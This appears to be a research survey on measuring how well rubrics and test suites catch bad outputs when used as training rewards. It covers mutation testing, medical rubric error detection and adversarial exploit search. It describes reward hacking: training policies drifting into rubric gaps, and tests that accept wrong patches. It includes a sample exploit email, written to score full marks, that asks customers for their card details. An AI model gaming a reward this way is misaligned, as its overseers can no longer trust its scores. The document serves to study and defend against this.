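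Hardware engineers had a similar idea long before language models wrote specifications. They can prove that a circuit design meets its specification, but the proof may succeed only because the specification requires little. *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking* (Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi, 2001) proposes flipping one signal in one state of the design and checking the specification again. If the specification still holds, it doesn't cover that part of the design. For example, "every request eventually receives a grant" still holds if the circuit also issues grants that nothing requested.

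### Passing the tests and rejecting every mutant

Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, applied the test, previously run on small exercises, to 420 functions from 121 open-source projects, half in Python and half in Java. They made mutants with standard operators and with a language model, and kept only those that failed the project's own tests, an average of about 24 per function. Each function also has a reference set of postconditions that rejects all its mutants, so a perfect score is possible. A model drafted these sets, and experts completed the ones that fell short.

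Five models then wrote postconditions from the code, from its description, or from both. A set of postconditions counted as complete only if it was correct and rejected every mutant. These are the results for the two best models, both since superseded:

| Model | Correct, one attempt | Complete, one attempt | Correct, best of five | Complete, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 82.2% | 29.2% |
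| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 80.2% | 44.6% |

Only a third of Claude's correct answers were complete. Comparing the models on correctness alone would have favoured Claude, although GPT-5 wrote more complete specifications. The gap between correct and complete was widest when the models saw only the plain-language description, which is the case closest to writing a rubric from an instruction.

Rejecting all of about 24 mutants is a strict standard, but most incomplete sets of postconditions must miss several mutants, not just one. GPT-5's completeness was 25.5% with all the mutants and only 26.2% with a random 80% of them. If each incomplete set had missed just one mutant, dropping a fifth of the mutants would have made about a fifth of those sets complete, a much larger rise. Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 missed mutants and found that in 78% of cases the postconditions didn't constrain the function's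 return value enough. Many of those values were single numbers or other simple types.

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) tested specifications that six language models and two older tools had written from the code of 782 Java methods. A verifier had confirmed that each specification was consistent with the code, but 22.7% of them had no postcondition.

Spec-Harness corrects a weakness in Lahiri's method. A verifier sometimes fails to prove a true statement, so a failed proof doesn't establish that a specification rejects an altered output. Spec-Harness has the verifier attempt two proofs, one that the specification allows the output and one that it forbids it, and scores only the cases where one of them succeeds.

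Of 14,934 verified specifications, 65.2% scored at least 0.75 for correctness and 40.1% did so for completeness, but only 35.6% reached that score on both. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring rules, which give 0 to a specification that lacks a postcondition or comes with altered code. When two human raters judged 100 specifications, their verdict on overall adequacy matched the combined score in 67 cases, so the score is only a rough guide for individual specifications.

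Houdini, one of the two older tools, failed most strikingly. On one benchmark, the verifier approved its specifications for 94% of methods, but only 2% reached 0.75 on both measures. Houdini also writes preconditions, which state the inputs a specification covers. In 90.7% of its verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so the postcondition never applied. A rubric could have a similar fault if the judge marks "if the email mentions a warranty, it gives the right dates" as met whenever the email doesn't mention a warranty.

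### Using the missed mutants as feedback

A model can improve a specification if it learns what the current version lets through. Le, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *SPECMIND*, give the example of a function that returns the largest number in a list that occurs at least as many times as its own value, or −1 if there is none. A complete postcondition needs four conditions:

- The result is −1 or a positive number from the list.
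- A positive result occurs often enough.
- No larger number in the list occurs often enough.
- If the result is −1, no number in the list qualifies.

In a single attempt, the model produced only the first condition. With repeated attempts and feedback, it added the second and third, but all three began with "the result is −1 or", so a program that always returned −1 would pass. The model found the fourth only when it could also try out ideas before submitting an answer.

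On the same 164 Python problems that Endres and colleagues used, this method reached a completeness of 89.6%, about two and a half times the figure for a single attempt. The method appears to use the same mutants for feedback and scoring, so this figure may be too high. Misu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving coding agents feedback from one set of test cases and scoring them on another. With feedback, the share of tasks on which OpenAI's Codex reached 0.75 on both measures rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on the other. The other two agents improved less, and Claude Code produced fewer specifications that the verifier could approve.

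### Tests that reward coding models

Coding models usually earn their reward by passing tests, and the same method can measure whether those tests are strict enough. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied it to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with a developer's fix and tests that check it. The researchers altered the fixes and ran the tests again. In 77% of the problems, at least one altered version passed.

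In one task, the developer changed how a function formats special characters in web text, and updated a second function that reads the result. The tests check only the first function, so they passed an altered version of the second, as well as a coding agent's patch that had failed to update it. The researchers had a model write new tests to catch the altered versions, and kept 1,014 of these tests for 211 tasks. With them added, the success rates of the ten best agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%. The 77% is the share of tasks with at least one surviving altered version, so it is not a mutation score.

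Tests can also be too strict. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged, a test rejected an alternative fix that followed the task description and that the auditing models considered reasonable. For example, one description requires a warning without giving its text, but the test accepts only the developer's exact sentence. On the tasks that survived the audit, 26.1% of the distinct patches that passed the tests were wrong.

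The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 audited tasks and, separately, on 512 original tasks of similar difficulty. Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher than training on the originals on two other benchmarks. Extra tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches made no detectable difference to the scores, though those benchmarks may also accept wrong patches.

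Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how weak a set of tests was before training on it. He sampled 16 solutions to each task from an untrained model and calculated what share of those that passed the usual tests failed a much larger set. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded solutions that failed the larger set during training. But on new tasks, models trained on the usual tests scored only 0.20 points lower than models trained on the larger set. This measurement therefore predicted where the reward would be wrong much better than it predicted lasting harm. The models were small (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and trained for 400 steps, so longer runs could turn out differently.

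### What a rubric lacks

Both measures are easy to apply to rubrics. A developer can report a rubric's mutation score and how many good responses it accepts, and can collect bad responses from the model's own attempts as well as planting defects. But a rubric only deducts points when a response fails a criterion, whereas a postcondition rejects any output that fails one of its conditions.

The larger difference is in how the tester knows that a mutant has failed. For code, the tester can find out by running the program or proving a statement about it. Most rubric criteria need a judge, and model judges can be unreliable even about code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a model whether newly written tests would block particular wrong patches, and then ran the tests. He had already discarded every test that the correct patch failed, but 16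 of the 42 tests that the model said would block a patch did not. If he had been unable to run them, he would have counted all 42 as successes.

Even when code can be run, someone still has to decide what it should do. In the SWE-Gym audit, a computer could confirm that a test rejected an alternative fix, but models had to judge whether the fix was reasonable. With a rubric, it usually takes judgement to decide both whether the mutant is worse and whether it fails the criterion. In the refund example, a program can check whether an email exceeds the 120-word limit, but it can't decide whether the email is polite.

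## Fault detection: whether rubrics catch the errors that matter

The refund rubric caught three of the five defective emails, but those five defects were invented. A model that writes thousands of real emails will make other mistakes, and the rubric might penalise nearly all of them or hardly any. Fault detection is the share of real errors that a rubric penalises. It is more informative than a mutation score but takes more work to measure, because someone has to find and confirm the real errors first. A mutation score is an adequate substitute only if it predicts fault detection. Software engineers have often tested whether it does, with mixed results.

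### Whether artificial bugs predict real ones

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, collected 357 real faults from five open-source applications and tried to detect them with both human-written and automatically generated test suites. Suites that killed more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after the researchers controlled for code coverage.

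Artificial faults can make tests look worse or better than they are, depending on how the faults are made. Andrews (2005) found that mutants made by mechanical operators resemble real faults, whereas faults that people plant by hand seem harder to detect than real ones. Endres and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's deliberate errors were easier to catch than its accidental ones.

Correlations can also mislead if the suites differ in size. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) randomly drew 31,000 suites of 3 to 3,000 tests from the developers' tests for five large Java programs. They compared each suite's coverage with the share of mutants it killed, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two measures rank the suites in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. With all sizes mixed, τ was at least 0.79 for every program.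 Among suites of the same size, it was always lower, and typically low to moderate. For one program, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to about 0.

For example, suppose each test has a 1% chance of catching a certain bug, whatever code it runs. A suite of 3 tests catches the bug about 3% of the time, and a suite of 300 tests catches it about 95% of the time. The larger suite also covers more code, so coverage correlates with bug detection across suites of different sizes, even though among suites of 300 tests, those with higher coverage are no more likely to catch the bug.

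Inozemtseva and Holmes counted killed mutants, so their study doesn't show how coverage relates to real bugs. Papadakis and colleagues (2018) compared mutation scores with real bugs and found a similar pattern. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) report in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* that the correlation largely vanished once Papadakis and colleagues held the number of tests fixed. Just and colleagues controlled for coverage rather than the number of tests, which may explain part of the disagreement.

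Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) proposed looking at individual faults instead, using probabilistic coupling to estimate how well a set of goals, such as killing certain mutants, represents a particular fault. For the refund email, a developer could ask how often a criterion that catches "the credit never expires" also catches "the law forbids refunds after 30 days". If it rarely does, a high mutation score is weak evidence that the rubric catches the second error.

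### When a language model writes the tests

The older studies mostly used human-written tests. Zhao and colleagues repeated them with tests written by 11 language models, which is closer to having a model write a rubric. They took 318 Java methods, which are small units of a program, from a collection of real bugs that includes a faulty and a corrected version of each method. The models wrote more than 100,000 tests. A suite of tests detected a bug if at least one of its tests passed on the corrected version and failed on the faulty one.

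Across models, average mutation score had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of bugs detected, and the correlation for average branch coverage was equally strong. With only ten tests per suite, the correlations were still 0.83 for mutation score and 0.86 for coverage. These figures are based on just 13 data points, and some models account for two of them, one with extended reasoning and one without. Within a single model, every correlation was weak, and those for coverage were usually below 0.2.

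Each model wrote one suite per method, so the comparison within a model mostly measures whether the model finds bugs more often in the methods where its tests score well. Models found bugs barely more often in those methods. If rubrics behave the same way, average mutation scores could help a developer choose between two rubric generators, but would be much less useful for finding and discarding the weakest of 10,000 rubrics from one generator.

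Larger test suites did not reliably kill more mutants or find more bugs here. The models wrote as many tests as each method seemed to need. In the older studies, researchers set the suite size and filled each suite from a common pool, so larger suites only added more tests of the same kind.

All these results come from models that saw the corrected code. When the models saw the faulty code, coverage was only weakly related to bug detection in every comparison. In one case, the faulty method treated two identical pieces of text as different because Java stored them as different types. A model that read this code wrote a test requiring that wrong answer. Mutation testing can't help here, because it starts from tests that the program passes, which excludes any test that exposes the bug.

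A rubric written from a mistaken reference answer has the same problem. If the reference gives the wrong dose of a drug, a mutant with the right dose would count as a defect, and the rubric could reach a mutation score of 100% while rewarding the error.

Another weakness of coverage is that nearly all model-written tests score well on it. Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, combined ten model configurations with four prompts. Coverage was close to its maximum for every combination, so it could not separate good suites from bad ones. Mutation scores differed a little, from 90.2% to 96.2% across the ten configurations. Similarly, when long rubrics already cover every explicit requirement, a developer can't use coverage to tell which are better.

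For rubrics, the number of criteria could confound the comparison, as suite size did in the older studies. A rubric with 30 criteria probably mentions more requirements than one with 5, and the judge has 30 chances to mark down a mutant, sometimes by accident. If long rubrics also caught more real errors, coverage and mutation score would both appear to predict fault detection, even though length was the common cause. Complicated instructions may also have longer rubrics and lead to responses with more errors to catch. A fair study would compare rubrics of similar length for the same instruction.

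No published study appears to have tested whether rubrics catch errors that models made on their own. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers planted the kinds of errors that medical models are known to make.

### Thirteen kinds of medical error

Doddapaneni and colleagues showed early on, with a benchmark of altered answers called FBI, that models acting as judges missed the drop in quality more than half the time. Most of those judges had no rubric for the specific question, so the result is mainly about judges rather than rubrics. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the rubrics of three medical benchmarks. Physicians wrote those of HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, and a model generated those of LiveMedBench from reference answers.

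The researchers compiled 13 types of error from published studies and revised them with a panel of clinicians. They then made pairs of answers as follows:

1. OpenAI's o3 answers a question from the benchmark.
2. Two models decide which types of error could occur in that answer. A dosage error, for example, is possible only if the answer mentions a dose.
3. Another model inserts one error and leaves the rest of the answer alone. It never sees the rubric.
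4. A program checks that the edit is small enough. A further model checks that the error is present, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and reads naturally.
5. The benchmark's usual judge scores the original and the altered answer separately, using the benchmark's own rubric.

Keeping the rubric hidden in step 3 is essential. Farrow and colleagues mention an earlier project that told a model to contradict the rubric being tested. Errors made that way always concern something in the rubric, so they can't expose what it leaves out. Mubric has a similar safeguard because its operators come from mistakes in real answers.

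To check that the errors mattered, 12 reviewers, including doctors, medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs. Two people reviewed each pair, and in 80.3% of the 234 reviews, the reviewer concluded that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs. Most disagreements concerned errors such as invented citations, which make advice more persuasive without changing it.

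Farrow and colleagues summarise the scores with a version of AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". In general, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen good item scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. Here, it compares each original only with its own altered copy:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(\text{original scores higher})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})$$

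A rubric gets 1 if it always scores the original higher, and 0.5 if it always gives a tie or picks a winner at random.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original higher | Tie | Altered answer higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

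Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. The HealthBench rubrics failed to penalise about 69% of the errors, counting ties and cases where the altered answer scored higher. HealthBench Professional did worst, probably in part because its rubrics average about two criteria, compared with more than 11 in HealthBench.

A better judge helped only a little. On a similar set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, the usual judge, GPT-4.1, scored the original higher in 30.8% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 39.8%. A third judge, GLM 5.2, reached 40.9% but also scored the altered answer higher in 17.2%. Ties remained the most common result for all three.

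### Why wrong doses and invented details escape

The results behind the averages differ widely by type of error. For each type, the table shows how many reviews found the error consequential, how often it lowered the HealthBench score, and how often the rubric had no question-specific criterion about the altered content.

| Error | What the altered answer does | Consequential | Lower score | No relevant criterion |
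|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | Advises waiting when care is urgent | 100% | 73% | 24% |
| Treatment error | Recommends a treatment against the evidence | 94% | 61% | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | Recommends a drug that is unsafe for this patient | 94% | 57% | 47% |
| Over-triage | Treats a minor problem as an emergency | 72% | 47% | 47% |
| Omission | Leaves out a critical step or safeguard | 94% | 34% | 35% |
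| Wrong diagnosis | Names the wrong condition | 78% | 31% | 41% |
| Overgeneralisation | Extends a finding to people it doesn't cover | 67% | 20% | 64% |
| Dosage error | Gives the wrong amount or schedule | 100% | 20% | 72% |
| Additional diagnosis | Adds a condition without support | 72% | 19% | 80% |
| Evidence fabrication | Cites a study that doesn't exist | 50% | 19% | 95% |
| Overconfidence | States a tentative conclusion as certain | 67% | 18% | 79% |
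| Threshold error | Gives the wrong cut-off for taking action | 100% | 16% | 88% |
| Failure to seek information | Doesn't ask for facts it needs | 56% | 0% | 33% |

The rubrics caught most of the errors in only three types: under-triage, treatment errors and missed contraindications. The last row is based on six pairs, and the clinicians saw only nine pairs of each type, so small differences mean little. But every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or threshold considered it consequential, and the rubrics missed at least 80% of each.

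Even the low detection rates overstate how often rubrics catch errors, because some of the score drops happen by chance. Wrong thresholds lowered the score in 15.8% of pairs and raised it in 12.3%. A wrong threshold shouldn't earn extra points, so most of the changes in both directions are probably noise from the judge. When GPT-4.1 graded all the HealthBench answers a second time, the result for about 13% of pairs changed to a different one of win, tie or loss.

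The last column of the table suggests why rubrics miss some errors. A physician who writes a rubric for a question about chest pain knows that the problem may be urgent and can require the answer to say so. But the physician doesn't know which drugs, doses and cut-offs a particular answer will mention, so can't write a criterion for each. Additions are even harder to anticipate, since an answer can cite any number of nonexistent studies. Likewise, the writer of the refund rubric can require an offer of store credit but can't list every false claim about it that an email might contain.

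Criteria about the altered content do help detect wrong numbers. Farrow and colleagues calculated AUROC for single criteria instead of whole rubrics. For wrong doses, it was 0.62 for these criteria and 0.51 for the general criteria that HealthBench reuses across questions. For wrong thresholds, the figures were 0.64 and 0.50. For fabricated evidence, even criteria about the altered content did no better than chance.

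Missing criteria can't be the whole explanation, because about 65% of the omissions had a relevant criterion but only 34% lowered the score. Some of those criteria may have been too loose, and the judge may have misapplied others. The original answers also scored only 0.61 on average, so many had already failed some of their criteria and couldn't lose points on them when an error was added. Developers who run this kind of test should record whether the original met the relevant criterion, so that they don't mistake these unchanged scores for flaws in the rubric.

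### How specific criteria help

In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues compared three kinds of rubric on 490 medical questions from MedHallu, a dataset that pairs a correct answer with a plausible false one. The first was a fixed list of 12 general criteria, such as "must be medically accurate". A model trained on OpenRubrics wrote the second, with about 8 fairly general criteria per question. The RubricHub method produced the third, with about 29 criteria per question, most of them naming particular facts. The table gives the AUROC with three judges, from weakest to strongest.

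| Rubric | Qwen3-14B | Llama3-70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed general list | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
| OpenRubrics | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| RubricHub | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

A criterion like "must be medically accurate" leaves the judge to work out what is accurate, so the result depends on what the judge knows. On the hardest questions, the weakest judge with the general list preferred the false answer more often than the correct one. A criterion that states the fact reduces this dependence. With the RubricHub rubrics, the weakest judge did almost as well as the strongest judge did with the general list.

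This comparison favors RubricHub because its rubric writer also saw the research summary from which the dataset's answers came. Its rubrics were also much longer than the others. When the researchers removed the fact-checking criteria to find out what made the difference, AUROC on the hardest questions fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. But 79% of the criteria were for fact-checking, so removing them also made the rubrics much shorter. Comparing individual criteria gives better evidence, because rubric length doesn't affect the result. Fact-checking criteria were twice as likely as the others to distinguish between the two answers.

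The HealthBench results show directly how length can distort a test. Farrow and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by the number of criteria. With the shortest rubrics, of 2 to 6 criteria, the original won 87.8% of the pairs that didn't tie, and the AUROC was 0.573. With the longest, of 16 to 31 criteria, it won only 67.8% of such pairs, and the AUROC was 0.597. These figures imply roughly the following outcomes:

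| Rubric length | Altered answer loses points | Altered answer gains points | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–6 criteria | 17% | 2% | 15 points |
| 16–31 criteria | 37% | 18% | 19 points |

A mutation score counts only the cases where an error loses points, so it would make the longest rubrics look more than twice as good as the shortest. Most of that advantage disappears after subtracting the cases where an error gains points. Any mutation test can make this correction without extra scoring. It doesn't correct for differences between the questions, which may also vary with rubric length.

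### Two attempts to catch more

Adding a criterion for each known type of error a rubric misses works much better for some types than others. Farrow and colleagues wrote 13 such criteria and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. The new criteria caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence, 86.4% of the over-triage and 61.8% of the treatment errors. They caught only 30.8% of the wrong doses, where the judge had to look for errors without being given the right dose, 16.7% of the wrong thresholds and 2.2% of the omissions.

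Each criterion flagged fewer than 2% of the original answers, except the one for failure to seek information, which flagged about 45%. But the criterion for fabricated evidence was apparently penalising almost any unfamiliar citation, so its low rate understated the risk of false alarms. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 altered answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still called the evidence fabricated in 29 of them. It did the same in 8 of 10 answers with real studies from before 2024.

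The original answers were a poor control for this criterion because they presumably contained few citations of that kind. A developer who relied on them would have seen 90.6% detection and 1.1% false alarms, and added the criterion to the reward. Training would then have discouraged the policy from citing real research. Each new criterion needs a control that resembles the error but is correct, such as a real study in place of an invented one, or a true statement about store credit in place of a false promise.

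The new criteria also overlapped. More than half of the answers with over-triage, a treatment error or a missed contraindication triggered at least one criterion meant for a different error. If the reward adds up penalties, one mistake could lower a response's score by several times what the developer intended.

The other remedy is to check each answer against web search results. GPT-4.1 split each answer into separate claims, turned each claim into a search, and judged whether the results supported it. The test used 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties, and it excluded omissions, which leave no claim to check. The system identified the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of the answers and judged it unsupported in 87.5% of those cases, so it caught about 78% of these errors that the rubrics had missed. It did particularly well on fabricated evidence and wrong doses.

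However, the system also judged the original text unsupported in 55.3% of cases. Nobody had checked the original answers, so some of these may be real mistakes by o3 and others true claims that the search failed to confirm. For wrong thresholds, the system flagged 73.3% of the errors it identified and 52.8% of the originals, a difference of only 20.5 percentage points. Using such a checker as a reward might teach the policy to make fewer claims, or only claims that are easy to find online.

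The number of searches required is another obstacle. The answers contained about 32 claims each, so checking all 153,600 responses in a training run would take nearly 5 million searches. It would be more practical to check a sample of responses before training and use the confirmed errors to test the rubric.

### Testing a rubric on real errors

The errors in these experiments were planted, so they don't show how often rubrics catch the mistakes that a particular policy makes. A developer could measure this by copying the design of the Java bug collection, which keeps a faulty and a corrected version of each method. Experts would read a sample of the policy's responses, mark the errors, and write a corrected version of each faulty response that changes nothing else. The judge would then score both versions. If *x_i* is the response with error *i* and *x_i′* is the corrected version, then

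$$\text{fault detection}=\frac{\left|\{i:\ r(x_i')-r(x_i)\ge\delta\}\right|}{n}$$

where *r* is the rubric reward, *n* is the number of errors, and δ is the smallest penalty that counts. With δ at 0.1, for example, the reward must rise by at least 0.1 when the expert corrects the error. The developer should also report how often the correction lowers the reward, because a rubric with a noisy judge can otherwise appear to detect errors by chance.

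Running the mutation test on the same rubrics would show whether mutation scores predict fault detection for this policy and this kind of task. If they do, the developer can use mutants to test the remaining rubrics. If they don't, the errors that the rubrics missed are a good source of new mutation operators.

This test covers only errors that appear in the sample, so it may miss rare kinds. Farrow and colleagues acknowledge that their list of 13 types is incomplete. If the errors are sampled at random, a simple formula can estimate how much the sample misses.

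### Estimating the errors nobody has seen

The formula is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to judge how many of the animals they have yet to catch belong to species they haven't seen. Böhme applied it to software testing in 2018, treating new program behaviours like new species. For rubrics, the "species" are kinds of error. If a sample contains *n* errors, and *f*₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, then

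$$P(\text{next error is of a new kind})\approx\frac{f_1}{n}$$

Suppose experts find 200 errors in a policy's responses and sort them into kinds, and 14 of the kinds appear exactly once. We can then estimate that 14/200, or about 7%, of further errors will be of a kind the experts haven't yet found.

This works because any error in the sample can be treated as if it were the next one found. Of the 200 errors, 14 are the only one of their kind, so an error picked at random has a 7% chance of being a kind that doesn't appear among the other 199. The next error should have about the same chance of being a kind not yet seen.

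A developer can use this to estimate a rough limit on how many errors the rubrics can cover. Suppose the rubrics have a good criterion for every kind of error in the sample, and one response in ten contains an error. A training run of 153,600 responses would then include about 15,360 errors, and roughly 1,075 of those would be kinds that no criterion was written to catch. General criteria might still catch a few.

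The estimate is only as good as its assumptions:

- **The errors are independent random draws.** Sixteen responses to one prompt may all repeat the same mistake. A kind that would have appeared once then appears many times, and the estimate comes out too low. Taking at most one error from each instruction reduces this problem.
- **The experts recognise every kind of error.** If no reviewer checks citations, fabricated studies never enter the sample, and the formula can't account for them.
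- **The categories stay the same.** Splitting "wrong dose" into "wrong amount" and "wrong frequency" can create more kinds that appear only once and so raise the estimate. The experts should settle how finely to sort the errors before they count them, ideally so that one criterion could cover each kind.
- **Future errors come from the same source.** The sample should use the same model and the same mix of instructions as the training run.

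Even when these assumptions hold, an estimate based on a count of only 14 is imprecise. If another 8 kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 3% or 11%. Even an estimate of 0 would mean only that unseen kinds are probably rare, not that the list is complete. The formula also doesn't account for severity, so the unseen 7% could be mostly trivial slips or include a dangerous one.

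The last assumption fails as soon as training changes the policy, so an estimate from the untrained model gradually stops applying. The formula also doesn't cover errors that someone searches for because they score well, since those aren't random draws. During a long run, a developer can draw a fresh sample at intervals and measure what share of its errors fall outside the original list. If that share rises well above 7%, the policy has begun to make kinds of mistakes that the rubrics were never tested on.

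## Exploitability: searching for a bad response that passes

A random sample of errors shows what a policy gets wrong today. It probably won't include the responses that could do the most damage in training, which are bad responses that earn a high reward. A developer can search for these directly by showing the rubric to a capable model and asking for a response that is bad but scores well. Such a response is an exploit. If *r* is the rubric reward and *y*₀ is a good response to the same instruction, a response *y* is an exploit when

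$$r(y)\ge r(y_0)\quad\text{and}\quad y\ \text{fails the intended behaviour}$$

Comparing *y* with a good response suits algorithms like GRPO, which reinforce responses that score higher than others in their group. It also catches cases where the good response scores badly, which a fixed pass mark would miss.

Mutation operators produce likely defects without regard to the rubric, whereas an attacker reads the rubric first and needs only one defect that it doesn't catch. If a rubric penalises 99 of 100 kinds of defect, its mutation score may be 99%, but the attacker will use the remaining kind every time.

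A policy in training normally never sees the rubric, but training reinforces whatever scores well, so the policy can drift into the same gaps. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that as the total rubric score rises during training, scores on some dimensions of quality systematically fall. Shan and Shao describe a gap of this kind in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used, where 90.2% of the weight rewards the presence of content. One criterion, for example, is that the response advises the user to consult a healthcare provider, which a policy can meet by adding a stock disclaimer to every answer.

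### An exploit of the refund rubric

The 146-word email with the false promises is an exploit of the original refund rubric. The repaired rubric penalises it, because it adds "has at most 120 words" and "promises nothing untrue". An attacker who reads the repaired rubric might write this instead, in 71 words:

> Dear customer, Thank you for writing to us. Our policy allows refunds within 30 days of purchase. Your request came after 45 days, so we are sorry to say that we cannot refund it. We would be happy to offer you store credit instead. To claim it, please reply to this email with your full card number, its expiry date and the security code on the back. Kind regards, Customer Services

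If the judge applies each criterion literally, this email scores 10/10 on the original rubric and 15/15 on the repaired one, a reward of 1.0 both times. No shop should send it, because it asks customers to email their card details. None of the mutants in the earlier test resembles it, and an operator such as "add an unsupported detail" would produce it only by luck. The attacker finds it by noticing that no criterion covers what the email asks the customer to do.

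### Questions that the evidence cannot settle

In a real test, someone has to establish that the response is bad. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, make this easier by choosing tasks for which they can say in advance what an honest answer looks like. Each of their 169 tasks consists of a few documents and a question that presses for a firm conclusion the documents don't support. The evidence may be too thin, for instance, or the sources may contradict each other. An honest answer has to say so. A certificate for each task lists what an honest answer must say and what it must not claim. The test then has four steps:

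1. The model under test writes a rubric from the question and the documents. It doesn't see the certificate, and its prompt doesn't hint that the question is unanswerable.
2. The attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer to get the highest score it can, honest or not.
3. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest answer from 0 to 100, without knowing which is which.
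4. The oracle, also Claude Opus 5, checks the attacker's answer against the certificate.

The attack succeeds if the answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest answer. Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 of the tasks and on a hard set of 45 tasks. They selected the hard set because attacks on those tasks had already succeeded against at least two of three reference models. The table gives the share of successful attacks for seven of the eleven models and for two fixed kinds of rubric.

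| Source of the rubric | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| One generic rubric that rewards decisive answers | not tested | 64% |
| Rubrics copied from the certificates | not tested | 0% |

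The first column better shows how common exploits are on such tasks, because the way the hard set was selected inflates the second. Exploits were also concentrated in certain kinds of question. With rubrics from three older Claude models, attacks succeeded on 52% to 60% of the tasks with insufficient evidence but on none of those with a false premise. A developer whose instructions rarely involve missing evidence might see much lower rates.

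In one task, the rubric rewarded an unsupported answer over an honest one. The user asks for the probability that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, prevents certain outcomes of Covid-19, and wants a single percentage to one decimal place, with no hedging and full fidelity to the documents. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients, so they don't support any percentage. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gives 15 points for a single percentage, 15 for avoiding hedges, and 20 for putting the chance of preventing infection at 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials exist. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100. The honest answer, that the documents give no basis for a probability, scored 36.

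The 20 points rest on bad reasoning, since a lack of trials doesn't show that a drug never works. But the 30 points for a single percentage without hedging come directly from the user's instructions. Both criteria would pass a check of explicit coverage, although together they penalise honesty. Adding criteria may not be enough to fix a rubric like this, because some of the existing ones are wrong.

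The generic rubric in the table was deliberately poor, since it rewards decisive, well-cited answers and penalises hedging. Seven of the eleven models still wrote rubrics that did worse than it on the hard set. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can show the attacker which false claim to make. But in Farrow and colleagues' medical tests, criteria that named particular facts helped judges recognise false answers. The two results are compatible, because a specific criterion makes the judge more reliable if its fact is right but rewards the error if its fact is wrong.

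A rubric could avoid exploits on these tasks by always rewarding a refusal to answer. To check for this, Qin and colleagues had three models write rubrics for 48 questions that the documents do answer. In all 144 cases, the correct answer scored higher than both an unnecessary refusal and a confident wrong answer. The deliberately poor rubric also passed, so this check rules out only crude faults.

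### Hints, new drafts and ordinary answers

An added instruction to reward faithful handling of the evidence and penalise overclaiming may have helped the models write better rubrics. When Qin and colleagues included it, successful attacks on the hard set fell from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Sonnet 5. With only 45 tasks, chance could explain the first two drops, and the third as well after allowing for three comparisons. The instruction seemed to help most when evidence was insufficient, where exploits across the three models fell from 31 to 20, compared with 27 to 23 when sources conflicted. Qin and colleagues didn't check whether the instruction also made the rubrics too favourable to refusals.

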